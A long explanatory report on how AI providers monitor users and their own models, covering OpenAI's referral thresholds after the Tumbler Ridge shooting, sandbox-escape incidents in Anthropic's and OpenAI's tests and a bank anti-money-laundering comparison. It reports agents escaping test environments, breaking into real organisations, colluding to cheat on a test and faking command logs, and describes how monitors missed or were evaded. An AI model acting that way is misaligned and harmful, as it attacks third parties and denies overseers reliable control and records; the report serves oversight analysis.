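OpenAI discovered her second ChatGPT account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Its lawyers have since said that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, as Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reported. The first period includes the June ban, so either the lawyers combined the two accounts or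 the second was already open when OpenAI closed the first. If it was already open, OpenAI missed an existing account, which should be easier to find than a new one.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago". Under the new criteria, a case can qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. In the letter, O'Leary also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use.

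If OpenAI had looser criteria before February, it could have applied them to people it had already banned. O'Leary does not mention any such search. Rechecking at least the hardest cases would have been a small job, since the Journal's sources described a staff meeting in summer 2025 that went through only about ten such cases.

In April, OpenAI described its process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). After an automated flag, trained reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". After a ban, it may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI describes no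 way to contest a referral to the police.

The words "imminent and credible" are almost the same as those OpenAI used to explain why it had not reported the shooter. CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the company's February description of its threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI has kept this standard but now requires less evidence to meet it, so an outsider can't tell from the published wording how much the threshold for reporting has changed.

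### Which step failed

Software that scanned everyone's conversations flagged the shooter's first account eight months before the attack. It is less clear what happened with the second account. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the logs contain passages of "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons, but does not date them. If any of those passages come from after June 2025, either the software missed them or nobody acted on the flag.

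Review also seems to have worked, if the plaintiffs are right about the two employees. But their judgement may look better in hindsight than it was, because a reviewer who wanted to report every violent conversation would also have been right about this one. To judge the reviewers, an outsider would need to know how many other people they wanted to report and what those people went on to do. In the one such case that is known, OpenAI staff debated reporting a Texas teenager who role-played school shootings with ChatGPT and uploaded a photo of himself with a gun and a map of his school. Leaders decided against it, and the Journal's sources knew of no violence by him since.

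The referral threshold is the most likely point of failure. Whatever the reviewers saw in June, the attack was eight months away, so a test requiring imminent danger could easily have excluded it even if OpenAI applied the test correctly. Requiring imminence makes sense for sending officers to someone's home the same night, but it works poorly for a person who may become dangerous over several months. OpenAI had no lesser form of report, comparable to the suspicious activity reports that banks file.

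The ban then made the threshold decision hard to correct. Taking ChatGPT away from someone who was using it to talk about shooting people was reasonable by itself, but it also stopped OpenAI from monitoring a user it had already identified, when it had most reason to keep watching. Closer examination after a flag normally produces more information about the user. Here it ended with one decision, and she continued on a second account without OpenAI recognising her. According to British Columbia's complaint, as Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* summarises it, the company held her name, email address, IP addresses and approximate location for both accounts.

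Leaving the first account open would also have been a problem, because OpenAI would have gone on serving someone it thought was breaking its rules on violence while its staff secretly read the chats. It would have been better to close the account and put its identifying details on a watch list, so that any other account with the same details went straight to a reviewer. In October 2026, OpenAI announced measures short of a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A user who expects the account back has less reason to open another. OpenAI still bans users for violating its policy on violence, so a case like this one could end the same way if OpenAI failed to recognise the person later.

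None of this establishes that a report would have stopped the killings. The province claims in its lawsuit that "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy", Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports. That depends on what officers would have found in the summer of 2025, what the law would have let them do, and whether the effect of any police action would have lasted until February. A report would have given people with more authority than OpenAI a chance to investigate, but how likely they were to prevent the killings is unknown.

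### How many people OpenAI reports

According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year. The company disclosed on October 30, 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September, a pace of over 800 a year, or roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier rate. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure comes from unnamed people, the two counts may not cover the same kinds of case, and ChatGPT's user base has changed. Even so, counting differences can't easily explain such a large increase, which is the best public evidence that OpenAI lowered its threshold in practice.

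OpenAI said its law enforcement referrals were disrupting violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by country, number of arrests or total for any earlier quarter. A Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 and then every six months, may fill some of these gaps, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

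OpenAI cited two referrals as successes. In one, it told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom police accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were missing, investigators could not see whether ChatGPT had encouraged him or whether the exchange read as fiction.

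The other case, from Florida, is apparently the one described in bzh.life's Ukrainian report *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. A classifier flagged the messages, an employee read them, and OpenAI told the FBI. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning firearms. Nobody can say whether he would have attacked her, but she was already afraid of him, and the referral led to her protection.

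OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material, which are compulsory, for the first half of 2026. That is about 700 a day, compared with a little over two a day for violence in the third quarter. Much of the difference is probably because software can match an image against known material, whereas judging a threat requires working out what a stranger means. The same page lists 28 emergency requests for data from governments in those six months, so OpenAI's own referrals now outnumber the emergency requests it receives.

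Other companies have said less about when they report conversations to police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, notes that Anthropic has no published threshold for doing so, though it reported two Claude conversations within six weeks, one of them about alleged threats to its chief executive.

### The case for a lower threshold, and the case against

A company that reports only the clearest cases will miss people who never state a plan. By OpenAI's account of what it saw, the Tumbler Ridge shooter was one of them. Police may also have information that OpenAI lacks, such as earlier calls to an address or a registered gun, which could make an ambiguous conversation alarming. They can only make that connection if somebody passes the conversation on.

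But most people who talk to a chatbot about violence will never hurt anyone. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts in a year, and ten belong to people who will go on to attack someone. These numbers are invented, as are the counts of attackers found in the table below, but the two reporting rates are close to OpenAI's old and new ones.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
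| Accounts reported to police | 20 | 800 |
| Future attackers among them | 2 | 6 |
| Future attackers missed | 8 | 4 |
| Other people reported | 18 | 794 |

The looser rule finds four more attackers but also leads to reports on 776 more people who would have attacked nobody, or 194 for each extra attacker. Some of the 776 will have made criminal threats or will need help that a visit could bring, so not all of these reports are mistakes. Many will be teenagers who were showing off or writing fiction.

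A referral can do them real damage. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI argued at the 2025 meeting partly that police arriving unannounced can distress a young person and their family. Its lawyers also wanted users to have more privacy, as did chief executive Sam Altman, the sources said. A referral also gives a private conversation to an authority that can keep it, pass it on, or read it without the context the user had in mind. An unknown number of people who fear this may stop telling ChatGPT about violent thoughts, including some it would have steered towards help.

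I think the two sides disagree more than they need to because they treat all referrals as the same. A report could contain only the relevant messages, from both the user and the chatbot, and could go to a unit that assesses threats before police send officers. The harm of a false report depends heavily on what the police do with it. OpenAI has promised direct contacts with Canadian police, which is a start, but it has not published what a referral contains or what it asks the recipient to do.

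### The lawsuits and the fight over the records

The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter had severely wounded, brought the first claim in March 2026. Seven suits followed in a San Francisco federal court in April. Those plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have warned the authorities, and that ChatGPT was defective because it neither challenged the shooter nor guided her towards real-world help, according to Ta Nea's *Οικογένειες θυμάτων μηνύουν την OpenAI για χρήση του ChatGPT από τον δράστη* (2026). Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

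Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, reported 30 more lawsuits in September, from school staff and students. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed those suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). He had already called Altman's apology "grossly insufficient" (Engadget, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

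The province and the local school district sued on September 21. They bring eight counts, including negligence and aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and seek the chat logs, changes to ChatGPT and the cost of a new school. They also dispute the privacy defence. The OpenAI privacy policy in force in June 2025 for users outside Europe and the United States let the company share personal data with authorities to protect the public. OpenAI's terms therefore allowed it to call the police but did not require it to.

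In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. It argues that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot as it covers books and video games, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product that can be defective, and that the company had no duty to warn anyone. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had relied on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, arguing that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

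Stacey's comparison is weak in one respect, since a therapist knows the patient and is trained to assess danger, while an OpenAI reviewer reads flagged messages from a stranger. The comparison is stronger if the reviewers did conclude that this stranger was dangerous, because they had then made the judgement that triggers a therapist's duty. A ruling for the plaintiffs on that ground could encourage companies to report almost everything or to review less, since they would be liable for what their reviewers notice and don't report. A duty to run reasonable checks, as well as to act on them, would remove the second option.

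OpenAI has also asked the court to move the cases to British Columbia. The plaintiffs say that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules could let some families recover little more than funeral costs. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley will hear the request on December 17. Separately, eight US states sued OpenAI in October, partly over claims that ChatGPT helps users plan violence, according to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* in The Indian Express.

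A second dispute concerns OpenAI's records. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company about its policies and its dealings with the shooter, and opened an investigation in June after it did not comply. In September the commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce the documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The commissioner is looking at how ChatGPT uses personal information in its replies, and whether those replies might influence behaviour.

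Meanwhile, in California, OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law as a reason to keep the chat logs sealed. Corley rejected that argument on December 3, noting that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest, and ordered the logs released with narrow redactions. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. The order concerns a dead user whose conversations are central to the case, so it doesn't make everyone's chats public. But it gives people reason not to assume that the law protects their chats as it protects their email, and it adds to the risk a provider takes on with every conversation it stores.

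### Alerts that families choose

OpenAI can warn parents as well as the police. Since autumn 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's. They can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or phone notification if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. It shares only the information needed to keep the child safe. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* lists a serious risk of self-harm and behaviour linked to eating disorders among the triggers.

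This is opt-in monitoring, although the parent does much of the opting in. It exposes far less than a referral does, and a false alarm leads to a conversation at home instead of a police visit. A parent also knows things about the child that a reviewer could not.

Parental alerts would probably not have helped in Tumbler Ridge. The controls arrived after the June ban, and OpenAI did not extend the alerts to accounts it had closed for violence until July 2026, five months after the shooting. It is still working on alerts for paused accounts. A teenager can also avoid the alerts by opening an account that no parent has linked, much as the shooter got around the ban by opening another account. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that the age prediction behind OpenAI's separate service for 13- to 17-year-olds has limits too. Alerting parents is a harder problem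 when the family is in danger, as it was in Tumbler Ridge, where the shooter's mother was among her first victims.

OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adults choose a "trusted contact" who would be notified when the user may need support. This suits people who worry about their own state of mind and want a friend to know, but someone planning to hurt others has little reason to nominate anyone.

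OpenAI does not appear to have published how many families have linked accounts, how many alerts it has sent or how many adults have named a contact. The best outside evidence on how well the alerts work comes from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology. It found in October that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all after conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. The original alerts were built for those subjects, and no comparable test of the newer alerts about violence has been published.

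## Developers' own test runs and internal agents

Developers use their own models heavily. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI give coding work to agents, and test teams set new models difficult tasks, including simulated break-ins. Developers trust these deployments most. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that models in such tests had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, without much of the monitoring the companies apply elsewhere.

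### Anthropic's three incidents

A common hacking test asks a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude reached the internet and broke into the systems of three organisations. The tests used an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model caused one incident each. Opus 4.7 did the most harm, reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data.

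Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and misuse monitoring that protect its public models, to measure everything the models could do. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found it about three months later. It started looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It halted all its cyber tests that day, searched the transcripts of 141,006 runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two victims it could reach at first had not noticed the incidents.

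In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a follow-up from August 31, Anthropic reviews its earlier work on monitoring its own agents and admits, "What this work missed was evaluations". It had watched some high-risk tests live, but generally it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of one transcript in 20 would have had only about a 26% chance of including any of the six bad runs among 141,006.

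Anthropic has since built a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It now asks testing firms to check before each test that the environment is sealed, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout.

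### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI's incident involved ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Agents driven mainly by an unreleased research model escaped their isolated environment through an internal service that supplied software packages. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack. His organisation, Redwood Research, investigated with METR, which evaluates AI models.

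According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes as it works. It covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests. General security software did raise alerts, and staff had seen early signs themselves. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

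| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July alert |
| June 27 | Security software flagged suspicious scanning of the research network | Traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the collapse of the package service | Found that agents had taken it over, rebuilt it, and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
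| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | Security software flagged unusual use of credentials | Stopped the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI detected the agents eight days after the break-in began and more than seven weeks after its staff first saw a warning sign.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, whereas under the new rule staff should stop a run if they are in doubt. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if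 nobody answers the page.

### Whether monitors were missing or failed

In Anthropic's case, the main cause of the delay seems to be missing monitoring. The transcripts existed, and a search found the incidents within about a day. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. But it is unclear whether anyone saw a sign of the problem and did not act on it. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a September letter that Anthropic had not answered whether anyone there or at Irregular noticed unusual network traffic before July 23, or whether anyone was responsible for reviewing network logs. It is also unclear whether the sample that Anthropic had reviewed included any of the six runs.

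OpenAI's existing monitoring worked on June 27. It produced an alert, and responders traced the alert to the right test but then let the run continue, a decision that more software would not have corrected.

Missing monitoring is a better explanation for the period after July 8, when the agents regained internet access. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, at least nine days earlier than the alert that ended the tests. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with what it learned from the incident. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it, because the agreement with Greenblatt's team excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. A page in July would have helped only if the responders had acted differently from those in June.

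A third incident that summer shows how much the response to an alert matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking exercise. Its general security software detected data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations over as many as four days before that alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran, and says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Like OpenAI, it relied on software that looks for ordinary security problems, but it stopped the runs after the first alert.

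### How closely the companies watch their own coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal coding agents much more thoroughly than they monitored these tests. Anthropic described its system in an April 2026 update on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on the first five months of OpenAI's system.

| | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI |
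|---|---|---|
| Share covered | For most staff, all reasoning and answers from the commonest agent tools and 5% from other agents; the full context for a smaller sample | 99.9% of internal coding traffic, by its own earlier figure; "a significant majority" of agent use, in August |
| Alerts | About 1% of monitored traffic, before a second stage removes 95% of the flags from the full-context monitor | About 1,000 of moderate severity among tens of millions of sessions; none at the highest level |
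| Human follow-up | Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week | Safety and security teams review escalated cases |
| Delay | Checks run after the agent has acted | Also after the action; OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a detection |

At most one session in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert from OpenAI's monitor, and many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing it. Either OpenAI's agents rarely misbehave or the monitor misses some misbehavior. As evidence for the first explanation, OpenAI says the monitor caught every incident that employees reported separately. That is a fairly easy test, because employees report what they notice, and they would also miss a well-hidden action.

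In a test Anthropic published, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get past the company's monitors, and the researcher's best method escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic thinks its model would be unlikely to find that method without being told about it. The monitors caught most other attacks, including all five that staff had written for an internal exercise.

The second stage saves reviewers time, but it has also filtered out flags about real damage. Claude Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had tuned it to detect more dangerous behaviour.

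Another deletion happened without any monitoring. ai.rud.is recounts an incident from Anthropic's August risk report in which an agent following outdated instructions started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted many jobs, and staff learned of it from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. At that point, Anthropic's monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters. By the end of August, it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its strongest models.

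### The case for an exemption, tested on the incidents

Developers have three plausible reasons to monitor themselves less than their customers. Checks slow research down, internal work is confidential, and the people involved are known and trusted.

Speed matters most in hacking tests, where the model is told to attack something. A misuse classifier built for customers would flag nearly every run, and one that blocked requests would ruin the measurement. That is a reason to turn off those controls, but not to leave the test unmonitored. A monitor that checks whether the model has left its permitted network can run through a normal test without raising an alert or changing the score. Monitoring is harder during training, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic modified its new classifier for training to avoid this.

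The companies also lost far more time after the incidents than searching the logs would have taken. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. They spent some of that time fixing security flaws that monitoring alone would not have removed.

Confidentiality is a weaker reason to limit monitoring here than it is for customers' logs, because a developer that monitors its own agents is reading its own records. It matters more when an outside firm runs the test, since the firm may have private test material and other clients to protect. But each company may then assume that the other is watching, so a clear agreement about monitoring is more important.

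Nobody at either company set out to attack the victims. The models took the harmful actions, so the honesty of the staff who started the tests offered no protection. Honest people also made several of the mistakes. Anthropic found, for example, that reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. Trust in contractors left another gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's bioweapons classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026.

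### The case for covering internal work first

The opposite argument is that internal deployments combine the newest models with wide permissions and few outside observers. The incidents only partly support the point about new models. An unreleased model accounted for most of the activity in the attack on Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. At Anthropic, however, the oldest of the three models did the most harm, and the newest stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real. Three incidents are too few to show a trend, but they are a reason not to limit monitoring to the latest model.

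At OpenAI, agents started with shared credentials that the company had issued for downloading software and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. They also tried to falsify records of their actions. Greenblatt found faked command results in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those his team examined. The fakes were easy to spot, and his team saw no agent succeed in changing the original logs. Monitoring is reliable only if agents can't alter the logs, which is harder to guarantee inside the developer's own network than on a customer's computer.

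The lack of outside observers is the strongest part of the argument. If a customer's agent misbehaves, either the customer or the provider can notice, but a developer testing its own model is both. Hugging Face did detect its intruder, and announced the break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. The victims in Anthropic's case gave it no such warning, and it went looking only because of what a competitor had published.

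On this evidence, developers should monitor their own tests at least as closely as they monitor customers, starting with agents that can run code or might reach a network. They can still leave blocking classifiers off when they would spoil a measurement.

### What the European Commission wants to know

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the European Commission before they made the incidents public. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes an official who said the incidents showed the importance of "really putting in place the necessary monitoring activities by the developers". The Commission later sent each company two requests for information and received replies on November 24. It wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether they affected European companies and how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's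 *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The companies may be able to argue that the EU's AI Act does not apply to these tests, because it contains exemptions for research. Those exemptions would probably fit OpenAI's unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells. But the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission finds a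 breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

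## Banks: basic checks for every customer, deeper checks for some

Banks have had decades to work out which customers to monitor closely, while AI companies have had only a few years. Banks look for money laundering, in which criminals hide the source of illegal money by passing it through ordinary-looking payments. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws require banks to know who their customers are, monitor transactions and report any that look suspicious. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, writes the detailed rules and receives the reports.

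Most countries base their anti-money-laundering rules on standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body with no direct power over banks. Under its risk-based approach, every customer gets a basic check. Banks add enhanced checks where they judge the risk of money laundering to be higher, and may simplify the basic check where they judge it to be lower. In February 2025 the FATF revised its standards to encourage simplified checks, partly because full checks can exclude poorer people from banking.

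### From opening the account to monitoring it

An invented company that imports ceramic tiles, with two owners and a dozen local builders as customers, shows how the steps fit together.

The bank begins by verifying the company's name, address and tax number, and asks who runs it and who owns at least a quarter of it. Bankers call this know-your-customer checking. Congress made customer identification compulsory in 2001. In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to verify a company's owners again each time it opens another account. In August it also permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). An investigator trying to find out who owns or runs the tile company may therefore depend on its bank's records. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence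 requirements* that a new rule on how banks must identify owners was coming.

The bank also asks what the account is for. The owners say they expect to pay two suppliers in Portugal about $30,000 a month. The bank's software can then compare every payment with this description of the customer's normal activity. The description has to be specific to the customer because a transfer that is routine for a shipping firm might be very odd for a hairdresser.

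Banks must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing seems suspicious. FinCEN received 21.5 million of these reports in the year to September 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

The bank decides how much more to check based on its risk rating of the customer. In practice, the FATF's examples of simplified and enhanced checks look roughly like this.

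| | Lower risk, such as a salaried worker | Higher risk, such as a company with opaque ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the account | The bank infers it from the type of account | The bank asks for details and evidence |
| Source of the money | Usually no questions | The bank asks and may want documents |
| Monitoring | Software, with less frequent updates to the file | Software and more frequent reviews by staff |
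| Approval | Routine | A senior manager |

The checks in the right-hand column are usually called enhanced due diligence. Location can also bring closer scrutiny. FinCEN makes money-transfer and similar firms along parts of the Mexican border report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. In September 2026 it narrowed the order from whole counties to particular zip codes in Texas and New Mexico, and dropped it in California and Arizona. There, the lower $1,000 limit applies to every customer in the remaining zip codes, whatever their history.

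### The importer's payments change

In March the payments to Portugal stop. The importer receives $180,000 from three companies that the bank has never seen before, and within two days it sends $170,000 to a new supplier in Hong Kong. The software raises an alert. The owners may have won a large contract and found a cheaper factory, or they may be passing on someone else's money, with invoices for tiles that nobody ships.

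An analyst looks through the account's history and contacts the owners. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, confirms that a bank may ask about the purpose of a transaction, the source of the funds and the recipient. If the contract, invoices and shipping papers match, the analyst closes the alert. Under guidance from October 2025, the bank does not have to document a decision not to report. This saves work but leaves less evidence for anyone who later checks the analyst's judgement.

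If the papers do not agree, the bank must send FinCEN a suspicious activity report, normally within 30 days. The duty generally starts at $5,000, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The bank needs only a reason for suspicion, such as a transaction with no apparent lawful purpose. In *Testimony of John Court* (2026), Court objected on behalf of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby for large banks, that this leaves the bank to find an innocent explanation and report the customer if it can't. An honest importer with muddled paperwork could therefore be entered in the same database as money launderers.

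That database is open to 464 agencies, but nobody has to act on a report. Filing one is a much milder step than referring an account to the police, as OpenAI's staff debated doing with the Tumbler Ridge account.

The bank must not tell the owners that it has filed a report, or give them information that would reveal one. A warning could help suspects escape investigation, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. But the bank may discuss the facts behind the report, such as the date and amount of the Hong Kong payment. It may also say that it is closing the account over suspected fraud or other suspicious activity, even if the owners could then guess that a report exists.

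FinCEN and the other regulators published this clarification on September 2, 2026, after banks and others asked what they could say. Banks may still say nothing. Pratt (2026) argued in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators should require explanations. Honest customers would benefit most, because they could produce the missing shipping papers. But a launderer would learn which payments to avoid, much as an attacker learns from an AI provider's notice that it has flagged a request.

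Filing does not oblige the bank to close the account. It can keep the importer, raise its risk rating and monitor it more closely. Since October 2025 the bank has not had to review the account by hand after a report to see whether the activity continues, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. American Banker's opinion article *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* predicted that banks would have to think harder about when monitoring should lead to action. Keeping the customer also carries risk. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and more than 100 other news organisations used leaked reports to show that banks could report payments as suspicious and go on processing them.

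Closing the account has the same drawback as OpenAI's ban in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the bank no longer sees what the customer does. But the bank's report stays in FinCEN's database. If the owners open an account elsewhere and another bank reports them, an investigator can connect the two reports.

### How much use the reports are

FinCEN counted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), a consultancy article that also cites FinCEN data, gives 4.1 million for the calendar year, about 2.2 million of them from banks and credit unions. The periods differ by only three months, which is too little to explain the gap. FinCEN's own total is the safer figure.

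There appears to be no official figure for the share of these reports that investigators use. In 2022 GAO found that the Justice Department's first annual statistics on their use had left out two agencies that track some uses.

The criminal investigators at the US tax authority publish the most detailed figures. In fiscal 2025, nearly 80% of their investigations had a main subject associated with a suspicious activity report, though the report may have contributed nothing (IRS, 2026). The share of investigations that began with a report is more informative. Filings under the Bank Secrecy Act started 11.7% of investigations, and about nine in ten of those filings were suspicious activity reports, so these reports started roughly 10% of investigations. Because these figures are shares of investigations rather than of reports, they do not show how many reports lead nowhere.

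FinCEN's review also gives figures for five FBI programmes, which add up to about 20,100 suspicious activity reports that included people under investigation, or 0.4% of the year's total. The share that proves useful is probably higher, because hundreds of other agencies search the database and a report can matter years later. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 people who use its search tool, 91% of those who query the data found the results valuable. FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness, and regular users are the people most likely to value the database. These agencies also have an interest in showing that the reports help.

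Critics have the opposite interest and sometimes misread the numbers. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, counted 28.7 million reports of all kinds, or roughly 78,000 a day. Three quarters of them were cash reports. Cato also said that suspicious activity reports had started the 11.7% of tax investigations, but that figure covers all filings.

GAO, which has less at stake, found that law enforcement accessed about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. That seems a good reason to require fewer of them. Based on 2018 figures, GAO reported that banks would have filed 65% fewer cash reports and 21% fewer suspicious activity reports if Congress or the Treasury had doubled the reporting thresholds. But in nearly half the investigations that the IRS opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had a cash report under $20,000, which banks would not have to file if the threshold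 doubled. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported in July that senior Treasury officials were discussing the thresholds.

In a GAO study of 11 banks, which used 2018 figures, identity checks accounted for 29% of compliance costs and reporting for 28%, according to RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). Compliance accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and under 1% at the three largest. GAO has no reason to exaggerate, but 11 banks are too few to represent thousands.

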